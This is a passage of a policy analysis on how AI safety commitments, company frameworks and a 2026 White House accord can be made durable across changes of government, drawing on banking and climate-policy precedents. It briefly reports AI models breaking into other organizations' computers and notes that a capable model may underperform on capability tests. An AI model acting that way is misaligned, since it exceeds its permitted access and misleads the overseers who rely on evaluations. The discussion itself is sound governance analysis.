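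Most of the companies' frameworks are vague about what level of risk is intolerable. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025) graded all twelve against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52 percent. Almost no company had set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specified which AI abilities would make it pause development. Older industries can estimate failure rates from decades of accidents, so the low scores partly reflect how young the AI field is. But without a stated risk limit or conditions for pausing, outsiders can't tell whether a company has broken its commitments.

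Some promises were clear enough to check. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document on the model about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, but Google said it had kept them.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far.

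*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the accord calls for. A company should have internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment for risks such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and breaking into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that those controls work, and an outside auditor should assess them independently. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

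The design is sensible. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported, in an article Basu cites, that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organizations' computers. A checking team alone wouldn't have helped, but a board committee that heard directly from the team might have.

The accord is much weaker on enforcement. It creates no new regulatory requirements, Mascellino reports, and mentions only that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start."

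The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's Super Intelligence Force on 3 December. By the end of the year, each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. Under a weaker promise quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

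In October the task force also told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the task force may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organization for safety standards. The task force's chairman, Jay Clayton, used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises a similar organization for stockbrokers. That organization can fine and expel its members, and it has power over them because federal law requires most brokers to join. If membership in an AI organization were purely voluntary, a company could leave and continue as before.

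### How Anthropic revised its promises

Anthropic published the first well-known safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It is the easiest company to study because it has kept a public record of changes to the policy. That record may make Anthropic look less reliable than developers that never promised anything specific.

| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
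| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promised to pause training if models became more dangerous than the company's safeguards could handle |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Gave the company more flexibility over safeguards, and allowed up to six months between some tests instead of three |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that the next level of security had to stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do; added regular public reports on risk |

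Anthropic made the 2025 change eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected at that level of security. The company may well have been right that insiders were a separate problem, but it changed the requirement just before having to meet it, when a commitment matters most.

The 2026 revision went further. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told Time that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. The new version still provided for a delay if the company believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The revision is an example of the time-inconsistency problem that Kydland and Prescott described, with a company in place of a government. Promising to pause was easy in 2023, when the dangerous models did not exist, but keeping the promise became harder as they got closer.

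Nine months later, Amodei (November 2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and decided to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. The company had withdrawn a promise to pause and then paused voluntarily, which suggests that its written policy was a poor guide to its behavior.

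The six-week delay probably gained very little time. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, modeled it in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, roughly 5 to 7 percent of its length. One likely reason is that other developers kept training and Anthropic continued its own smaller-scale research. The estimate doesn't count what Anthropic learns about security during the delay, or the effect on rivals if some of them copy the delay.

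Restraint works only if nearly every leading developer takes part. If each of the six companies that signed the September accord had an independent 0.9 chance of keeping a costly promise, the chance that all six would keep it would be 0.9^6, or 0.53. At 0.8 each, it would be 0.26. A joint pause can fail because of a single defector, whereas disclosure laws can work even if only one state keeps its own. Companies' decisions also aren't independent, as banks demonstrated in 2024.

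### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021 with 43 banks and United Nations backing. Members promised to bring the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050 and to set interim targets for 2030. At its peak the alliance had more than 140 members, including the six largest American banks, and its members held about 40 percent of the world's banking assets.

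In 2022, 19 Republican state attorneys general demanded documents from those six banks. Republicans in Congress argued that climate alliances were illegal cartels, and Texas threatened to exclude members from its bond business. The banks stayed until after the 2024 election. Goldman Sachs left on 6 December, followed by Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley. JPMorgan was the last to leave, on 7 January 2025, 32 days after Goldman Sachs and before Trump took office.

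No federal law or order had changed. The banks were responding to what they expected from Washington and to existing pressure from Texas and other states. Most said they would keep their own climate targets, although Wells Fargo abandoned its targets within two months of Trump's inauguration.

Canada's largest banks left in January, and Japanese banks followed in March. In April the remaining members voted to loosen the alliance's temperature goal. HSBC and Barclays left that summer even though Britain's government supported climate action. Barclays said that with most global banks gone, the alliance no longer had the membership to support its work. The alliance closed on 3 October 2025.

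The banks' departure from the alliance may have made little difference. *Business as Usual* (2024), by Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez, used detailed European bank lending records to compare members with other banks. Members had not cut lending to the sectors they had targeted for decarbonization, and their borrowers were no more likely to set climate targets. Banks had joined quickly partly because membership required so little of them, and they also gave up little by leaving.

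AI companies face the same antitrust risk. The September accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and a joint decision to slow down could look like an agreement to restrict output. The Trump administration is unlikely to sue over meetings it arranged, but the next attorney general or the states could. The Defense Production Act allows officials to approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims, but the accord did not use this process.

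### Are company promises independent of who governs?

The idea of outside checks survived the change of party in the White House, since it appears in both the 2023 pledges and the 2026 accord.

Companies follow federal politics closely. On 4 February 2025, two weeks after the inauguration, Google dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons. A month later, reporters noticed that Anthropic had removed the Biden-era pledges from its website, though the company said it still stood by them.

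A promise can also bring a company into conflict with the government. In February 2026 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and the department labeled the company a supply chain risk. A federal judge in California blocked much of this the following month. Anthropic kept its promise, but other developers saw how much business a company could lose by doing so.

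Anthropic's six-week delay, however, suggests that a company with unusual leaders can act on its own for a while. No official had asked Anthropic to slow down, and Vice President JD Vance had praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). But a plan can't assume that Anthropic's leaders will still be in charge in ten years, or that their competitors will think as they do.

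### What makes a promise enforceable

A company's promise is harder to break when an outside party can sue over it. Only some of those parties answer to the president.

| Basis for enforcement | Who can enforce the promise | Does enforcement depend on the president? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The other party | Only if that party is a federal agency |
| Consumer protection law | Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general | Yes for the FTC, no for states |
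| Securities law | SEC, investors | Largely for the SEC, no for investors |
| State law on published safety frameworks | The state's attorney general | No, but Congress can override the law |
| Agreement with a state attorney general | That attorney general | No |

The FTC can sue a company that deceives the public about its practices. Google paid the agency $22.5 million in 2012 over misleading statements about tracking users of Apple's browser. The FTC could in principle sue over broken promises in the accord on the same grounds. But since *Slaughter* the president can dismiss the agency's commissioners, and Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force* that Trump chose the FTC's chairman as one of the task force's two heads. A president who thinks companies should police themselves is unlikely to want the FTC to bring such a case.

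Securities law gives investors their own right to sue. If the registration statement for a public share sale contains a material falsehood, buyers can recover their losses without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares in September 2026, and its leaked prospectus warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," as Basu reports. A false claim in that document about how the company tests its models could be very costly, but a frank warning mostly protects the company. Securities law punishes companies for misleading investors about a danger but doesn't stop them from creating it. Courts also often dismiss general statements about valuing safety as too vague to sue over.

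An audit provides evidence for any of these cases, but it can't compel a company to act. Its value depends on who chooses the auditor and who reads the result. Under the accord, the company hires the auditor, and the findings go to a committee of its own board.

OpenAI has made firmer promises to California and Delaware. Their attorneys general agreed not to object to its October 2025 restructuring after it accepted conditions, including that a safety committee would keep the power to halt a model's release. This condition resembles the accord's fourth layer, except that state officials, who don't answer to the president, can hold the company to it.

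Statutes can make safety commitments enforceable across a whole industry. California's SB 53, for example, lets the state fine a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework. Such laws can also make companies more careful about what they promise. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the California law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later, it dropped the policy's promise to pause, which California probably couldn't have enforced because the policy was voluntary.

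## How a plan can be built to survive a change of president

No single instrument is quick to adopt, hard to end and able to bind every frontier developer. The times in this table are rough estimates based on the cases in earlier sections.

| Instrument | Time to adopt | Who can end it | Reach over frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Weeks or months | Any later president | Whatever an existing statute allows, such as compulsory reports |
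| Agency rule | One to three years | A later administration, usually after a year or two of work; Congress; a court | Whatever the statute behind it allows |
| Federal statute | Years, and most bills fail | Congress, normally with 60 Senate votes; a court. A president can also leave it unenforced | Every developer in the country, up to licensing or a halt |
| State law | One or two years | The state; Congress; a court | Developers that do business in the state, mostly through disclosure and lawsuits |
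| Treaty | Several years | In practice, the president | Foreign developers too, but usually only through each country's own laws |
| European Union law | Three years or more | EU institutions | Developers that offer models in Europe |
| Technical standard | Two or three years | The standards body; anyone who stops following it | None, unless a law, contract or insurer requires it |
| Company commitment | Weeks | The company | That company only |

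The obvious approach is to build the plan on several policy instruments at once. How much that helps depends on whether the plan needs all of them or can work with only one.

### Chains and backups

Suppose a plan uses three instruments, each with a 0.5 chance of lasting ten years, and they fail independently. The plan's chance of surviving ten years is 0.125 (0.5³) if it needs all three instruments and 0.875 (1 − 0.5³) if any one is enough.

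If a plan needs the Commerce Department to license auditors, the auditors to examine developers, and a federal commission to fine those that fail, one hostile official at any step can stop it. A plan to make developers report serious incidents has backups, because California and the European Union already require reports and New York will from January.

Instruments rarely fail independently, though. Suppose a single event that removes all three has a 0.3 chance of happening, and each instrument still has a 0.5 chance of lasting overall. Each then has a 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, chance of lasting if the event doesn't happen.

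| What the plan needs | Chance of survival if failures are independent | Chance of survival with a shared shock |
|---|---|---|
| All three instruments | 0.125 | 0.26 |
| Any two | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Any one | 0.875 | 0.68 |

The possibility of a shared shock raises the chain's chance of surviving, because its parts now tend to survive or fail together, but only to 0.26. It lowers the chance for the plan with backups to 0.68, and adding a fourth instrument would raise that only to 0.70. Cutting the chance of the shock from 0.3 to 0.1 would raise the three-instrument plan's chance to 0.82, even if each instrument were no more durable than before. Choosing instruments that different people would have to end therefore helps more than adding instruments that one president or one Congress controls.

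A federal statute that preempts state law is the clearest example of a shared shock. The House draft of June 2026 would have displaced much of California's and New York's frontier AI laws at once, and the Senate draft that Stan reported on in September would also override state laws. However, the preemption proposals reviewed in *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) exempt what state governments buy for themselves, so a state could probably still refuse to buy from developers that don't test their models.

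Court rulings can have the same effect, as *Slaughter* did when it exposed members of dozens of commissions to dismissal at once. An election that gives one party the presidency and both chambers of Congress can too. Within six months of returning to office, Trump had revoked Biden's AI order, dropped his chip export rule and signed cuts to his clean energy credits. Company commitments offer less protection than they seem to, since banks began leaving their climate alliance before Trump took office.

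### Doing first what a successor can't undo

In *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems*, Levin, Cashore and colleagues (2012) ask how a government could adopt climate policies that bind later governments. They suggest three questions for any proposal: what makes it hard to reverse from the start, what makes its first supporters more committed over time, and what brings in new supporters. They consider the first helpful but the other two essential. A large change made all at once is often reversed after the next election, so they prefer small steps that make further steps easier.

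One example is American health insurance. In the 1930s, prepaid hospital plans gained tax-exempt status, a minor concession at the time. Membership in the Blue Cross plans rose from 600,000 in 1937 to more than 15 million in 1945. Employers, hospitals and insurers learned to work within the private system, and colleges trained people to run it. Each year the system became harder to replace with a public one.

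For AI, the equivalent small steps are those whose results a new president can't undo, which Lowande and Poznansky call outcome immutability. Once a government publishes its evaluations of AI models and the methods behind them, anyone can keep using both. Staff who learn to test models at a federal center can take their skills to a state, an auditor or a foreign regulator if the center loses its budget. Levin and colleagues recommend training programs for another reason: trained people want work and become a constituency for the policy.

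Equipment that lets inspectors check what a data center's chips are doing would be expensive to install but would cost little to leave in place. Still, it is less permanent than a published report, because a new administration could stop reading the data, and the equipment would need replacing when operators replace their AI chips every few years.

All this depends on officials doing the work before the president leaves, since otherwise a successor has nothing to undo. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review of 45 federal AI requirements, of which fewer than 40 percent could be confirmed as implemented from public records.

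British Columbia's carbon tax, one of the policies that Levin and colleagues praised, has since failed. The province introduced the tax in 2008, used the revenue to cut other taxes, and shared some of it with municipalities and school boards, which would lose money if the tax ended. The tax survived a change of governing party in 2017, but the province ended it on 1 April 2025, according to the Government of British Columbia's *Carbon tax elimination* (2025). Global News (2025) reports that the government rushed the repeal through the legislature overnight so that the tax would end on the same day as Canada's federal version.

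Seventeen years is longer than most AI plans need, and a parliamentary majority can repeal a law far more easily than the US Congress can. Still, the municipalities and school boards did not save the tax. *Durable by Design?*, a book on climate policy, notes that governments have also scaled back or dismantled other policies that once looked ambitious and popular.

### Bills that are ready before an incident

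A disaster can give a stalled bill the votes it lacked. In 1933, senators introduced a bill to strengthen American drug regulation, but it stalled for years. In the autumn of 1937, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. Congress passed the bill the following June, with a new requirement that companies show a drug is safe before selling it. That law is still the basis of drug regulation in the United States.

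Supporters of AI oversight could prepare in the same way. Members of both chambers have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), but supporters still lack a text that enough people accept. The June House draft had sponsors from both parties, yet House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Negotiating in a quiet year leaves time to settle preemption and funding, and to add a provision letting state attorneys general enforce the law if federal officials won't.

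Haste after a shock also helps people with other goals. Within seven weeks of the September 2001 attacks, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which included surveillance powers the Justice Department had wanted for years. Many of the most disputed powers were due to expire in 2005, but Congress made most of them permanent. After an AI incident, opponents of regulation may have their own bill ready, perhaps one that increases funding for a military AI race. A draft written for cyberattacks may also not suit an incident involving a biological virus.

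### Duties that begin at a measured capability

A duty that begins on a fixed date relies on a forecast of how fast AI will improve. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many tests, began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024. Suppose officials had expected models to reach a dangerous level in six years and set a duty to begin then. At the faster pace, models would have reached that level in a little over three years, almost three years before the duty began.

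The law could instead say that the duty begins when any model passes a specified test, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help. Congress could then pass the law before compliance costs anyone much, which should weaken the opposition. Companies could also anticipate the duty. Harvard Kennedy School's *Designing Durable Climate Policy* reports that the economist Joseph Aldy recommends telling regulated firms in advance what new information would change a rule, so that they can track it and plan.

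Existing AI frameworks rarely specify what evidence would justify revising them. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) compared four frameworks, including Executive Order 14110 and the EU's AI Act, and found that each could be revised but none specified such evidence. They don't think this is necessarily a flaw, because nobody can list every contingency for a technology this unpredictable.

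A capability trigger also needs someone to measure the capability. If only the federal testing center can declare that a model has the capability, a president can prevent the duty from starting by leaving the center without staff. Possible remedies are to let any accredited laboratory run the test, or to assume that every model above a certain size has the capability until its developer shows otherwise.

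Companies may test half-heartedly, and a capable model may underperform. The measure can also change. Epoch AI moved its index to a new statistical method in November 2026, according to its *Our latest work*, so a law that relied on an index score would have to specify the version. Companies will also lobby hardest as the trigger approaches, much as Anthropic narrowed its own security requirement just before it had to meet it.

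### Wording that both parties can defend

Federal rules on agencies' own use of AI suggest what both parties will keep. The first Trump administration required agencies to list their AI uses in December 2020, and that requirement has survived both changes of party since. But according to Gaikwad and colleagues, the April 2025 memorandum dropped two of Biden's additions, notice to affected people and a right to opt out. The lists were useful to officials of either party. Testing frontier models could be defended in a similar way, on the grounds that any president needs to know what the models can do before a foreign government finds out.

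People can support the same plan for different reasons. Levin and colleagues describe how environmental groups backed voluntary registries of greenhouse gas emissions as a step toward compulsory reporting, while companies joined to get credit for cuts they had already made. Large AI developers that already comply with California's law might likewise support a national version because it would impose the same costs on their rivals.

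However, how a policy is worded affects what it covers. Trump signed his June 2026 order as a cybersecurity measure, and it covers only models that are good at hacking. Levin and colleagues also warn that coalition-building can entrench very weak rules. If a law justified on security grounds has no protections for workers or civil rights, people who care about those issues may not defend it later.

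### Revision on a schedule

Carlson and Fri (2013), in *Designing a Durable Energy Policy*, argued that energy policy has to last for decades and still adapt to new information. They called their discussion preliminary because little formal research existed. That year they also helped organize a workshop of policy scholars. According to the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *Establishing a Durable Governance Framework for Energy Policy* (2013), the participants agreed that a durable policy should send industry a clear long-term signal, have a process for acting on new information, evaluate its results, and produce outcomes that important groups value.

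A later and longer study, Carlson and Burtraw's *Lessons from the Clean Air Act* (2019), defines a durable policy as one that keeps achieving its aims after its original supporters lose power. In their view, one of the federal act's strongest features is that the EPA must review its national limits on common pollutants every five years, a duty citizens can enforce in court. The EPA set such limits for fine particles, whose dangers became widely known only in the 1990s, and concentrations fell 37 percent in fifteen years. They argue that scheduled revision makes a policy last longer because companies can plan for changes and a new administration has to address the accumulated science before it can drop a limit.

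The schedule can also be wrong. Carlson and Burtraw's *Introduction* (2019) to the full book describes how the act's acid rain program lowered its cap on sulfur dioxide in two steps, had no way to lower it further, and essentially collapsed. The Renewable Fuel Standard had the opposite problem because it required a new target every year, and the EPA sometimes announced the target after that year had ended.

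These lessons come from one statute, which the researchers chose partly because it had worked. Some of the lessons have also held up better than others. The researchers expected the act's features to keep it moving forward under Trump, and they considered California's special authority over car emissions one of the act's most durable parts. Congress has since overturned California's latest waiver, and the EPA has rescinded the finding behind its climate rules.

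Five years is too long between reviews of an AI law. A review every year or two would fit better, with a deadline that states or citizens could enforce. If officials miss the deadline, the existing rule should stay in force. A law with a sunset date can lapse instead, as the cybersecurity information-sharing law did in 2025. The June House draft would have extended that law only through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), so the same risk would have returned nine years later.

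### The case against durability

Elections are supposed to change policy. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that one generation has no right to bind the next, and used mortality tables to argue that every law should expire after 19 years. Madison replied that later generations benefit from what earlier ones did, and that regular expiry would cause uncertainty and bitter fights over renewal.

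Levin and colleagues compare a society that binds itself to a smoker who pays someone on Monday to hide her cigarettes on Thursday. The smoker binds only herself, but a president who entrenches a policy also binds people who voted against it, many of whom may have thought about the risk and judged it differently. Levin and colleagues call inaction on climate change irrational because scientists broadly agree about the danger. Researchers agree much less about the dangers of advanced AI, so planners have a weaker claim to know what future voters ought to want.

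Inaction can bind future voters too. If a government lets a developer release a model that causes a catastrophe, no later election can reverse the catastrophe. This justifies entrenching some protection against irreversible harm, but not every rule in a plan.

Early rules may also be wrong, and the more supporters a mistaken rule attracts, the longer it lasts. The US Navy's early contracts gave light-water reactors a decisive head start, whether or not they were the best design for power stations, and by the mid-1980s they made up more than 80 percent of American nuclear capacity. An AI law that created a profitable industry around one kind of audit could entrench that audit in the same way. However, Kolt and colleagues argue that strong intervention can be easier to justify early, despite the poor information. Border closures, for example, work best before a disease has spread.

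The last objection is that a later government inherits the powers an earlier one built and may use them badly. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, develops this argument in a mathematical model of governments that use AI to make their own administrative decisions. The model does not cover rules for AI developers. Officials set fixed criteria and keep records to make these decisions defensible, but a later government that wants to abuse the system can submit different versions of a decision until it learns what passes review.

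In a simple form of the model, each attempt at abuse has probability a of passing review and lasting long enough to do harm. If officials can make M attempts at each of N decision points, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − a)^(MN). If a is 0.001 and M is 50, that chance is about 0.05 for one decision point and 0.63 for twenty. Standard criteria raise a because officials can reuse what they learn. Clear rules and records help at first by exposing open violations, but in Peterson's model further standardization can eventually help abusers more than it helps the people monitoring them. A later government that wants to repair the system may stop partway because rebuilding it would take too many resources.

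Peterson derives these results from assumptions about how officials learn and how well reviews catch them, and doesn't test the results on data from any government. The paper does make predictions that others could check, such as that after a change of government, agencies that rely more on automated procedures will get more of their contested decisions through review.

The argument has to be extended to cover frontier developers, but the worry is reasonable. The Senate draft includes a power to block unsafe models, which a president could use against a company whose model gives unwelcome answers or that turns down military work. In February 2026, the Defense Department punished Anthropic for such a refusal even without that power.

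Peterson's safeguards would help here too. They limit how often officials can try, separate the people who test from the people who decide, and provide fast appeals. It also matters which powers a plan makes permanent, because a hostile president can do little harm with a law that makes companies publish their test results, but a great deal with a power to license or block models. Congress could leave the publication duty without an end date and make the blocking power expire every four or five years unless renewed. A plan that needed the government to be able to block dangerous models for ten years would then depend on Congress renewing that power at least once, probably under a different president.
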